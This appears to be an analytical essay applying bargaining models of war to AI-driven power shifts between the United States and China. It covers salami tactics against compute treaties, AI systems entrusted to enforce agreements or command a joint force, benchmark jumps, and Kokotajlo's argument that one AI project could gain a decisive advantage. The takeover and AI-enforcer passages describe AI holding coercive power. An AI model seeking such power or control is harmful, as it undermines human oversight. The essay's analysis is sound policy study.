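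The model also assumes that the borrower always repays if it can, because it needs continued access to credit. This assumption is least convincing in the highest-stakes case, where a state has gained a decisive lead in AI. That state might no longer need lenders, and they would have no way to make it repay. Advance payment looks more useful for a moderate rise, in which the stronger state still depends on trade and credit with the rest of the world.

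### Dividing the gains before anyone leads

States might also agree early, before they know which of them will rise. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines such a deal between the United States and China. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. The two countries would fix their shares of future resources before either could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which here means enough power to take nearly everything.

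In its example, each country has an even chance of gaining the advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. The article assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same to a government, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Such a government would consider the gamble no better than a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

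The gains from a deal are what remains after each country has received just enough to accept. They shrink as the outcome becomes easier to predict:

| Chance that the United States gains the advantage | Gains from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Delay therefore reduces the gains from an agreement even if neither side knows whom the news will favour. Suppose the chances are even today, but in a year one country will have a 90 per cent chance, and each is equally likely to be that country. Waiting until then reduces the gains from 98 to 60 per cent. If one country is already ahead, it may want to hold out for better terms, but Forethought argues that its rival could offer it a larger share and still benefit from an early agreement.

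A serious objection to renegotiating step by step is that each revision will favor whichever side has become stronger, so neither side is insured against falling behind. Both also have a reason to race for a strong position before the next revision. Forethought notes that the original deal might break down as a result. It does see some advantage in agreements that run for a fixed period, since states may be more willing to sign what they can later review, and it cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which provided for a review after thirty years.

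The size of the gains depends heavily on how much governments dislike risk. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth about 5,000 units, the same as an equal split. It would gain nothing from insurance, but would still save whatever a war or a race would have destroyed. Leaders who want to dominate, or who think second place is no better than defeat, may be closer to this case than to Forethought's.

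The calculation also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. On Forethought's figures, an equal split can hold despite a lot of disagreement, and fails only if at least one side puts its own chance of winning above about 92 per cent. If governments were more willing to take risks, and valued resources by their square root, the split would fail once either side put its chance above about 70 per cent. That lower threshold could matter, because American officials think they are ahead and Chinese officials think they can catch up.

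Even when both sides want such a deal, the date of signing does not help enforce it, because a country confident that it could take everything has as much reason to break an old agreement as a new one. Forethought recognises this and suggests that the two countries could keep their resources and forces growing in proportion, so that neither gained a decisive advantage and each could punish small violations. If this worked, the total power shift would stay close to zero and Krainin's condition would never apply. The plan would fail if a country could secretly build up the technology it needed to pull ahead.

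### Letting AI systems enforce the deal

AI might also provide the enforcement that agreements between states lack. Forethought suggests that each country could give an AI system authority to retaliate against violations, even when retaliation no longer served the country's interests. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was a crude version of this, meant to ensure a nuclear response if an attack destroyed the leadership. An AI system could respond to small violations with small penalties. Each country could also install a system that damaged its own assets if it broke the agreement.

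A more ambitious version is a joint armed force controlled by AI systems that both countries helped design and that are bound to the terms of the deal. A human force strong enough to discipline great powers would itself be worth capturing, but Forethought argues that the motives of jointly designed AI systems could in principle be easy to verify and hard to tamper with.

If such an enforcer worked, power shifts after it took control would no longer produce new demands, so only the shift up to that date would count. If states are patient, war destroys 20 per cent of the stake and each step is 3 points, the total shift stays below the 25-point limit as long as the enforcer is in place by the eighth step.

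The enforcer would not need to be perfect either. Suppose the whole rise would shift power by 40 points, and the enforcer would either prevent the rising state from using any of that gain or fail completely. The declining state's expected loss stays below 25 points as long as the chance of failure is below about 60 per cent. If the declining state could achieve as much through sabotage as through war while losing only 1 per cent of the stake, the chance of failure would have to be below about 2.5 per cent.

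Verification is the main difficulty. Engineers can inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and still not know how it will act in a situation nobody has tested. In a jointly built system, the country with the better researchers might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Separate national systems have a similar problem, because each government has to trust that its rival's system will punish the rival. Forethought is unsure whether such mechanisms would work, though it is more hopeful than not. It also thinks leaders may find them too strange to rely on.

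Timing is also a problem. Governments would need very capable AI before they could trust it with weapons and treaties, and much of the power shift could happen while they were developing it. They would have to agree on who builds the enforcer, test it and hand over control before the leading state became strong enough to do without it. If one country transferred its forces first, it would be weaker until the other followed, and the enforcer could not yet prevent this new power shift.

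## When small concessions leave one side with nothing

In Powell's and Krainin's models, power shifts for reasons outside the negotiations, such as economic growth or new technology. But a concession can also shift power. A state that gives up a strategic hill is easier to attack. If a state lets its rival exceed a limit on computing power, the rival may soon have better AI. The rival can then use what it gained to demand more, and continue until there is little left to concede.

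### Gains too small to fight over

Salami tactics means taking a series of gains, each too small to be worth fighting over. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said in the late 1940s that he had defeated his domestic rivals by cutting them off slice by slice.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a child must have invented the tactic. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight, though he never did anything that clearly broke the rule.

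The tactic works because commitments are vague in their details. No government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. A rival can test the threshold by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If the other side protests, the rival calls the incident an accident. If the other side does not protest, the rival repeats it on a larger scale and treats the first incident as a precedent.

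Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident meant to be too small to provoke an American response.

### When each concession strengthens the next demand

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that share a territory. In each round, one state proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps all the territory permanently. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. A state facing a demand for territory can therefore still fight at its old strength, but if it accepts, it enters the next round weaker.

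Fearon shows that the declining state won't fight at the start, even though it can foresee all the later demands, provided that a small change in territory always brings a small change in the chance of winning. A sudden jump in power could still cause a war. Conceding a slice of territory gives the declining state one more round of peaceful use of what it still holds, but worsens its position in the next round. The smaller the slice, the less its position suffers, so some slice is always small enough to make conceding as good as fighting. The rising state demands exactly that much. It has no reason to fight either, because it receives the whole bargaining surplus.

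Let xₜ be the rising state's share after round t, p(x) its chance of winning when it holds the share x, and c the declining state's cost of war. In Powell's restatement, each demand satisfies

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁)) / (1 − δ) − c = 1 − xₜ + δ[(1 − p(xₜ)) / (1 − δ) − c].

The left side is what the declining state expects from fighting now, and the right side is what it keeps in this round plus the present value of fighting in the next. The state can't count on the next round being worth more than fighting, because the next demand will again leave it indifferent between conceding and fighting.

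If a state's chance of winning simply equals its share of the territory, the equation reduces to

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9 and c is 2, meaning that the declining state's losses from war would equal two rounds of all the benefits. Having all the benefits forever is worth 10 rounds of them today, so those losses are a fifth of everything at stake. The slice is then 2 × 0.1², or 0.02.

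To check this, suppose the two states start with half each. Fighting is worth 3 to the declining state (half of 10, minus 2). If it concedes 2 percentage points, it gets 0.48 in this round. Fighting in the next round would be worth 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today, so conceding is worth 3 in total, the same as fighting now. If the rising state demanded 5 points instead, conceding would be worth only 2.7 and the declining state would fight.

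The declining state therefore gives up 2 points in every round, and after 25 rounds it has lost its entire half of the stake without a fight. It could lose everything even sooner. After 15 rounds, its share is down to a fifth and fighting is worth nothing to it, so its rival could demand the rest at once. Fearon notes that a state this weak would rather cease to exist peacefully than suffer a war it would almost surely lose.

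The declining state resists harder because it expects further demands. If territory had no effect on power, the rising state would take 20 points in the first round and then stop. When territory does affect power, the rising state gets only 2 points in the first round, but after ten rounds it has taken the same 20 points and keeps taking more. Holding talks twice as often would roughly halve the amount taken in each round and leave the yearly loss about the same.

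Peaceful renegotiation therefore doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. These two states could revise their agreement 25 times in a row without fighting, and an observer who counted only wars would call the arrangement stable. But from the first day, an equal split that its rival can keep revising is worth only 3 to the declining state, while a permanent equal split would be worth 5. A guarantee against further demands would be worth as much to it as avoiding the entire cost of a war.

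### When concessions settle into a stable division

Whether the demands ever stop depends mainly on how much each concession changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon calls it defence dominance when territory has little effect on the odds, so that even a small state can defend itself well, and offence dominance when the effect is large. The table uses the example's figures and an equal starting split, and varies only this effect.

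| Change in the chance of winning for each point of territory | First slice | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (defence dominance) | 3.6 points | The division settles at 90 to 10 |
| 1 point | 2 points | The declining state loses everything |
| 1.5 points (offence dominance) | 1.4 points, then growing | The declining state loses everything |

Under defence dominance, the declining state loses territory faster than it loses strength. Eventually its remaining territory is so small compared with what it could win by fighting that it refuses to give up more. In the table, this happens only when it is down to a tenth of the territory, a division few governments would consider acceptable. The division is so lopsided because war would inflict losses on the declining state equal to a fifth of everything at stake. If those losses were only a twentieth, the division would settle at 60 to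 40.

When offence has the advantage, the first concession is smaller because the declining state has more to fear from conceding. But each loss weakens that state so much that the next demand can be larger. The state making the demands can also be the one that loses ground. If it started with less than 40 per cent of the territory and war cost its rival a twentieth of the stake, it would have to make one concession after another to avoid being attacked.

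Fearon shows that these two patterns hold under almost any rules of bargaining, as long as the starting division is not too equal when offence dominates or too extreme when defence dominates. In the middle case, where each state's strength equals its share, the result depends on who makes the offers. He also conjectures that a division neither state would fight to overturn should last if both had to consent to any change. This favours treaties that the parties can amend only by agreement, but a veto is of little use against a rival that acts without waiting for consent.

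It is unclear which pattern fits AI. Fearon mentions the common view that nuclear weapons favour defence between major powers, which suggests that neither the United States nor China would be eliminated as a state. They could still end up with very unequal shares of what AI produces. If extra computing power helps a state build AI that speeds up its own research, each gain would make the next one easier, as under offence dominance. If the trailing state can easily copy the leader's methods, it would lose less strength by conceding computing power, and the demands might stop earlier.

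### What makes small encroachments attractive

In Fearon's model, each demand is a fait accompli, in which one state takes territory without the other's consent and the other has to accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. States often expand this way. Maass, in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory through a fait accompli than through a coercive threat.

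Maass used a formal model to identify five conditions that make salami tactics attractive to a state:

1. Retaliation would be costly for its rival.
2. The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the gain.
3. The gain costs little to make.
4. The state can calm its rival's fear of further demands.
5. The state expects the first gain to make others possible.

His first case is the American annexation of Florida from Spain. In 1810, President Madison sent a single agent to encourage a revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the area. American forces took Mobile in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson captured all but one of the remaining Spanish forts, and President Monroe let Spain believe that Jackson had acted on his own. Spain could not risk a war because its empire was already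 collapsing. It ceded Florida in 1819 in exchange for a firm border with Spanish Mexico, which American leaders expected to violate eventually. Within three decades the United States had annexed everything from Texas to California.

The other case is Russia's expansion into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Russian troops occupied Abkhazia and South Ossetia within days, and later moved border fences further into Georgia at night. In Crimea, soldiers without insignia seized the parliament and airports while President Putin called them local self-defence groups. Maass thinks Putin probably expected sanctions for Crimea and went ahead anyway, because he valued the peninsula highly and nobody was likely to take it back. So even reliable punishment may not deter a state if it can keep what it takes.

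Maass chose both cases because they fit his model, so they illustrate the conditions but don't test them. We can't learn from them how often states in the same position held back, or how often a rival stopped them after their first small gain.

### When the victim cannot see how much the rival took

Fearon's peaceful result requires the declining state to know exactly how large each slice is. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) examines what happens if it does not. One side takes some share of what is at stake. The other sees only an imperfect signal of how much was taken, then either accepts or starts a conflict that destroys what both could have had.

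Conflict then sometimes breaks out, even though each side knows what the other wants. If the responding side always accepted, the claimant would take more than that side could reasonably tolerate. The responding side therefore has to resist whenever the evidence looks bad enough, even though the claimant will sometimes not have overstepped. Reassuring messages do not help, because a claimant that had taken too much would send them too.

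The risk of conflict grows as the responding side's observations become less accurate. If the error in those observations has a standard deviation as large as the whole stake, the claimant gets its way only 38 per cent of the time. With an error a tenth of that size, Wolitzky's formula gives about 95 per cent, so about one claim in twenty still leads to conflict.

When the same two sides meet repeatedly, the result depends on whether both can see the evidence. If they can, they can agree on a visible line and treat any crossing as a reason for conflict, which may hold the claimant to a modest share. If only the responding side sees the evidence, this kind of deterrence fails under the fairly simple strategies that Wolitzky considers, because the claimant can't tell whether its rival let a violation pass or never noticed it. He gives the example of governments and companies that conceal successful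 cyberattacks against them, which spares them from having to decide how to respond but makes the next attack harder to deter.

A further result is that if conflict is irreversible, the chance that the two sides are still at peace falls towards zero as the rounds continue. The danger persists because, if it faded, the claimant could safely take more, which would bring the danger back. So a state that cannot see its rival's encroachments clearly may lose ground for years and still end up in conflict.

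### How small breaches could wear down an AI limit

The following examples are hypothetical. Suppose a treaty bars the United States and China from training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power.

A state could, without violating the treaty, train several models just under the computing power limit and combine them into a system as capable as the ones the treaty was meant to prevent. As training methods improved, it would also get more capability from the permitted computing power each year, so the limit would become less restrictive in practice without anyone agreeing to change it.

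The treaty might exempt models that a developer uses only internally, because inspecting every experiment would expose commercial and military secrets. A state could then keep its strongest models unreleased while using them to write software, plan cyber operations or speed up AI research. It could gradually extend access from a few researchers to whole ministries and still call it internal testing.

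A state could also exploit an agreement's definitions. If the limit applied to training new models but not to adjusting existing ones, a state could make each adjustment a little longer than the last until it was in effect training a new model. Schelling (1980) describes the general method in *The Strategy of Conflict*. If one side can show that a term such as "productivity" has several meanings, the other side's audience can no longer tell whether anyone has kept the commitment.

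Most of Maass's conditions would probably apply. If the other state responded strongly, it could lose the whole treaty. The gain would be difficult to reverse, because developers would keep what they learned even if they deleted the model, and copies are easy to hide. Relabelling a project takes almost no effort. A government could also blame a private company for the breach, much as Madison and Monroe blamed rebels and a disobedient general.

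### Countermeasures in treaty terms

If a treaty treats any excess of up to 5 per cent as a measurement error, and each tolerated excess becomes the starting point for the next, the limit will have more than doubled after 15 excesses of the full 5 per cent. The parties could prevent this by measuring every excess against the original limit and capping the running total. They would have to count agreed increases separately from tolerated ones, or the cap would also block legitimate updates.

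Even with a cap on the total, the breach that finally exceeds it may be as small as the earlier ones, and the state that has to respond may be weaker than when it signed. Numbers are also hard to defend as stopping points. Schelling gives the example of a negotiator who insists on a wage of $2.0714 and cannot explain why $2.0244 would not do. A commitment to a principle, such as tying wages to the cost of living, is more convincing.

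The parties could therefore prohibit a whole practice, such as letting AI systems start large training runs without human approval, instead of limiting its amount. Fearon's model supports this up to a point. If the territory in the worked example came only in blocks of 5 points, the declining state would fight rather than give one up, and its rival would prefer the equal split to a war, so the series of small demands that can gradually take everything from one side would never start. But indivisible blocks can also cause a war that finer adjustments could help avoid, if one state would rather fight than live with the present division and the other would rather fight than concede a whole block.

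Reciprocal steps would keep the balance of power without anyone having to punish a minor breach. If one state exceeded the limit by 5 per cent, the other could do the same, or take something of similar value elsewhere, as Maass suggests for territorial disputes. This works badly if the second state lacks the chips to use its extra allowance. Even when it works, both states exceed the limit, so it protects their relative power but not the safety the limit was supposed to provide.

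Automatic responses come closest to the visible line in Wolitzky's model. For example, any confirmed breach could trigger six months of extra inspections or a suspension of chip sales, without a new political decision. Both sides have to see the evidence, so a government may have to reveal how it found the breach. Some responses will also punish a state that complied, because any inspection can be wrong. Temporary penalties reduce the harm from these mistakes.

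The size of the penalty is a harder problem. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain from a breach, or the violator still benefits on average. But larger penalties are more tempting to waive, because they usually hurt the government imposing them too. Schelling's alternative is to respond harshly to a small breach now and then, without warning, so that the rival can never be sure which breaches are safe. Between nuclear powers, though, an unpredictable response to what might be an honest mistake could be more dangerous than the breach.

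Maass would rather prevent encroachments than punish them. For territory, he recommends fortifying key points and stationing forces that can slow an invader. The equivalent for AI might be inspectors inside data centres, or chips that cannot join a large training run without permission from both parties. A state would then have to bypass these controls openly to start such a run, and could not simply start it and leave its rival to decide whether to react. But governments would have to pay for these measures and accept the intrusion in advance, and Maass admits that states are often unwilling to invest in protecting what looks like a minor interest.

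## Whether smooth AI progress means a smooth shift in power

In Fearon's model, the declining state can keep conceding without war as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The hopeful argument about AI similarly depends on each technological advance shifting power only slightly.

Particular AI abilities can improve suddenly while computing power and average test scores, the usual evidence for gradual progress, rise fairly smoothly. Even an ability that improves steadily may add almost nothing to a state's power until it passes some threshold, and then add a great deal.

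### Steady averages and abrupt gains

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about twice the rise the trend predicts for the two months since OpenAI released the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point, and one unusually good model doesn't show that the trend has changed. The supply of computing power has also grown fairly steadily. Since 2024, the capacity added each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year.

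Results on single tasks are much less regular. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the October *Epoch Brief*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score recorded by the ARC Prize Foundation rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. No AI model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network before April 2026.

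An average can rise in a straight line even if performance on every task in it jumps. Suppose an index averages AI models' scores on 100 tasks, and each month the models go from failing two of the tasks to mastering them. The index rises by exactly 2 points a month. If one of the tasks is shutting down a rival's power grid, the index still rises by only 2 points in the month models master it.

Steady improvement in reliability can also produce a jump in success on long tasks. If a model has to get 32 steps right in a row and is 90 per cent reliable at each, it has about a 3 per cent chance of completing them all. At 95 per cent reliability the chance is 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 72 per cent. In real attacks a model can often retry a failed step, which improves its chances, but the pattern holds for any task that one mistake can ruin.

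AI researchers have debated this question under the name "emergent abilities". In 2022, a group from Google and elsewhere reported that some abilities were absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Critics at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved smoothly when given partial credit. Both observations fit the example of the 32 steps. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure for the balance of power, because a state may gain little from an attack that fails at the last step. The results of 2026 also show that large gains can arrive within months, even if partial credit would have shown steady progress along the way.

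### What benchmarks no longer measure well

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks no longer reliably measured horizons above 16 hours. If a test's tasks are too easy, a model that is far better than its predecessor can score about the same as one that is only slightly better.

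METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models are still improving quickly at work a computer can check, such as coding, but are weaker at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

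AI systems' poor judgement may currently be holding back the automation of AI research. If so, a modest improvement in judgement could greatly speed up research, and that speedup would be hard to predict from a chart of coding ability.

Charts that cover only public models can also miss a change of pace. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and included models the company has not released. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. So capabilities may not grow smoothly even when computing power does.

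Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) He thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single step up followed by progress at the old rate.

Even without a jump, doubling the pace of progress halves the time over which small shifts add up. In the earlier example, the rise from a 33 to a 62 per cent chance of winning had to take at least about eighteen months for peace to remain possible. If power kept pace with capabilities, a rise that would have taken two years at the old rate would now take one, which is below that minimum.

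Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks don't reveal much about real work. He reports that the length of research tasks AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. His objection also applies to the Anthropic estimate, which rests on benchmark scores. Anthropic's employees report being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Naam's evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, so it can't settle what is happening at Anthropic. Together, the findings suggest that capabilities are growing faster on tests than in practice, though how much faster is uncertain.

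### When one concession brings a jump in power

Fearon also considered territory that contains a mountain range or a river. Once a state gets across that barrier, its rival may suddenly become much easier to attack, so one small concession can greatly change the odds of winning.

Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits and both states are very patient. The rising state holds 30 per cent of the territory but has a 55 per cent chance of winning a war. Fighting would give it an average of 44 per cent of the benefits (55 per cent of 80), so it demands more land. The next slice contains a mountain pass that would raise the rising state's chance of winning to 65 per cent.

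The declining state could get 36 per cent by fighting now (45 per cent of 80), but only 28 per cent by fighting later if it gives up the pass. Because the rising state makes every offer in Fearon's model, the declining state can expect only about that much if it concedes, so it goes to war. If the states are patient enough, even a much smaller jump leads to war.

Both states would be better off if Fearon's rising state could commit to not exploiting the pass. The jump in power causes a war only if one state would rather fight than accept the present division of territory. If the rising state had already held half the territory, it would have preferred to stop at the pass. Fearon therefore expects moderate imbalances to be the most dangerous. When the states are roughly equal, neither gains by fighting over the division, and when the imbalance is extreme, the stronger state already has nearly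 everything it could win.

Powell thought this made war look too likely, since most borders have some natural obstacle that would produce at least a small jump. He traced the result partly to Fearon's treatment of the losses from war as a fixed amount, which becomes trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits as the states become more patient. If war instead destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, a jump rules out every peaceful deal only when it exceeds d / (1 − d), the same limit as for one round of bargaining.

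In the example that limit, d / (1 − d), is 25 points, so a deal can survive the 10-point jump from the mountain pass, but only if the declining state has enough influence over the terms. If it makes the offers, it can give up the pass, let the rising state have the 52 per cent that it could then win by fighting, and keep 48 per cent, much more than the 36 per cent it would get from a war. But according to Powell's appendix, a jump of any size can still lead to war if the dissatisfied state makes every offer.

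In an agreement on AI, the equivalent of the mountain pass might be a cap on computing power just below the amount needed to automate AI research. The declining state could agree to raise the cap several times and then refuse the next increase, even if it was no larger than the others. But it can refuse only a jump that depends on its consent. If its rival reaches the threshold through its own discovery, the declining state has to decide before the discovery whether to fight, and the limit for one round applies directly.

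### How better detection could threaten missile submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles protect a state's ability to retaliate because a rival cannot find them all. Suppose a state keeps ten of them at sea, and AI helps its rival analyse sonar and satellite data. The rival's chance of locating each submarine rises by 5 percentage points a year. If it finds each one independently of the others, its chance of locating all ten changes as follows:

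| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all ten | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | |
| 85% | 20% | 9 points |
| 90% | 35% | 15 points |
| 95% | 60% | 25 points |
| 100% | 100% | 40 points |

Detection improves by the same amount every year, but most of the change in what the rival could do comes in the last two years. War would also become less damaging to the attacker in those years, because a strike that destroyed every submarine would prevent retaliation. The states would therefore have to negotiate over a larger shift in power just as the bargaining surplus shrank.

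The table exaggerates the danger in some ways, because the attacker would have to destroy every submarine before any could launch, and deal with the other side's land-based missiles and bombers too. The assumption that each submarine would be found independently of the others could make the estimate too high or too low. A discovery about how submarines disturb the water might expose all of them at once, and a countermeasure might then hide them all again.

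### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even AGI. He reasons that weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that one warhead that gets through can do intolerable damage. He therefore finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike.

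He also doubts that superior intelligence can remove the risk from war. Germany defeated France in 1940 partly by deceiving it about where the main attack would come, but the plan could have failed disastrously if French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner. An AI system might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. In the submarine example, an attacker that could locate each boat with 95 per cent reliability would still have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one.

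Weisiger makes a strong argument against attacking on the basis of nearly complete information. The argument is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that hiding will remain easier than finding, which AI might change. He mentions speculation that AGI could reveal where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons, but he doesn't rule it out.

His best support is the history of countermeasures. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets, and a state whose submarines became easier to find would presumably respond too. If it kept twenty at sea instead of ten, a rival with a 95 per cent chance of locating each one would find all of them only 36 per cent of the time. But submarines take years to build, so this would work only if detection improved slowly or the state started early.

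Outside nuclear war, too, Weisiger expects new abilities to bring less power than people assume. An army that relied on AI-controlled drones would lose them quickly and could advance only as fast as its factories replaced them. A country that won on the battlefield might still be unable to govern what it had conquered, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. Limits like these would spread the effect of a sudden gain in AI capability on the balance of power over years.

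Cyber operations are probably the main exception, because software needs no factories. GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI has restricted to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Epoch found that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, could build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It failed against Chrome, and Weisiger points out that even an advanced AI system can't reliably get into a computer disconnected from outside networks. Still, a jump in hacking ability could produce a jump in power within weeks, at least until defenders used similar models to repair their systems.

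### Whether gradual progress can still produce a decisive lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he put the chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more. By contrast, many people who expect gradual progress also expect rivals to stay close together.

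His reason was that a short lead is worth more when technology moves fast. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. He thought that any great power of the industrial era could have conquered the rest of the world with a 30-year lead. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be. Technology projects often have leads of this length, and secrecy can preserve them. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

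In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in his earlier argument, the claim that the leading project would probably keep its lead, measured in years, while progress accelerated. He now thought he had confused the number of secret discoveries a leader has with the time its rival would need to catch up.

Suppose the leader has made 100 discoveries that its rival has not, and the rival makes 50 a year. The leader is two years ahead. If both later work ten times as fast, the rival makes 500 discoveries a year, and a lead of 100 discoveries is worth only about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 1,000 discoveries.

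A leader that kept all its work secret and used nobody else's could meet that requirement, because it would also accumulate discoveries faster. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from research that everyone can use, its lead in years shrinks dramatically as progress speeds up.

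Despite the retraction, Kokotajlo still believes that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs to become dominant. If the lead it has and the lead it needs both shrink to a tenth of their former length, acceleration alone does not change the likelihood of dominance. The outcome then depends on how much of the leader's progress its rivals can copy.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher often cited in support of gradual progress, doubts that a company could gain such an advantage. But Kokotajlo quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. The two therefore disagree much less about rival states than about companies.

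If superintelligence emerges from a thousand incremental steps, as Mazarr expects, no country will suddenly become dominant, but most of the steps could still favour the same side. The uneven progress he expects would help keep power balanced only if the fields in which each country leads are about equally important. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review distinguished an advantage across many capabilities from an overwhelming advantage in a single important one, such as finding submarines. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion.

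Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Top AI companies keep overtaking one another, and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the widely used Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Both companies are American, so this is weak evidence about one state's lead over another. Mantell and Stewart provide more relevant evidence. They found that the best downloadable model matches the cybersecurity scores that the best restricted models reached six to seven months earlier. A state that used only downloadable models would be about half a year behind on these tests. By Kokotajlo's original reasoning, that lag would be decisive if AI progress were about 50 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution.

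Other evidence suggests a lead would be harder to copy. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Anthropic is also speeding up its research with models that nobody outside the company can download, so its rivals lack both its discoveries and the models that help produce them. Gradual progress probably makes a decisive lead less likely than a sudden breakthrough would, because rivals have more time to copy or respond. But it protects rivals much less if the leading state can keep both its methods and most of the computing power to itself.

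### Signs of a coming jump

For bargaining, a warning has to come at least one round before the jump, while the states can still change their agreement.

On long tasks, evaluators can count how many steps a model completes before it fails. In the 32-step example, increasing reliability per step from 90 to 95 per cent raises the average from about 9 steps to 15, even though the model still finishes less than a fifth of the time. Tracking this count would give governments some notice before models started to succeed regularly. They would get no such notice if one very hard step blocked all the others, because the count would stay flat until a model solved that step. They would also get none for a dangerous ability that nobody had built a test for.

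Large data centres take time to build, so they can reveal months in advance that a state will soon have much more computing power. But they would not have revealed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which came mostly from AI's help with research.

*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and has proposed tracking perplexity to monitor the pace of AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of writing. An unusually large improvement could be an early sign of a more capable model, before the developer had finished training it. But perplexity would not capture gains from later training, which rewards models for correct answers and has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It also doesn't show which abilities a better model will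 have.

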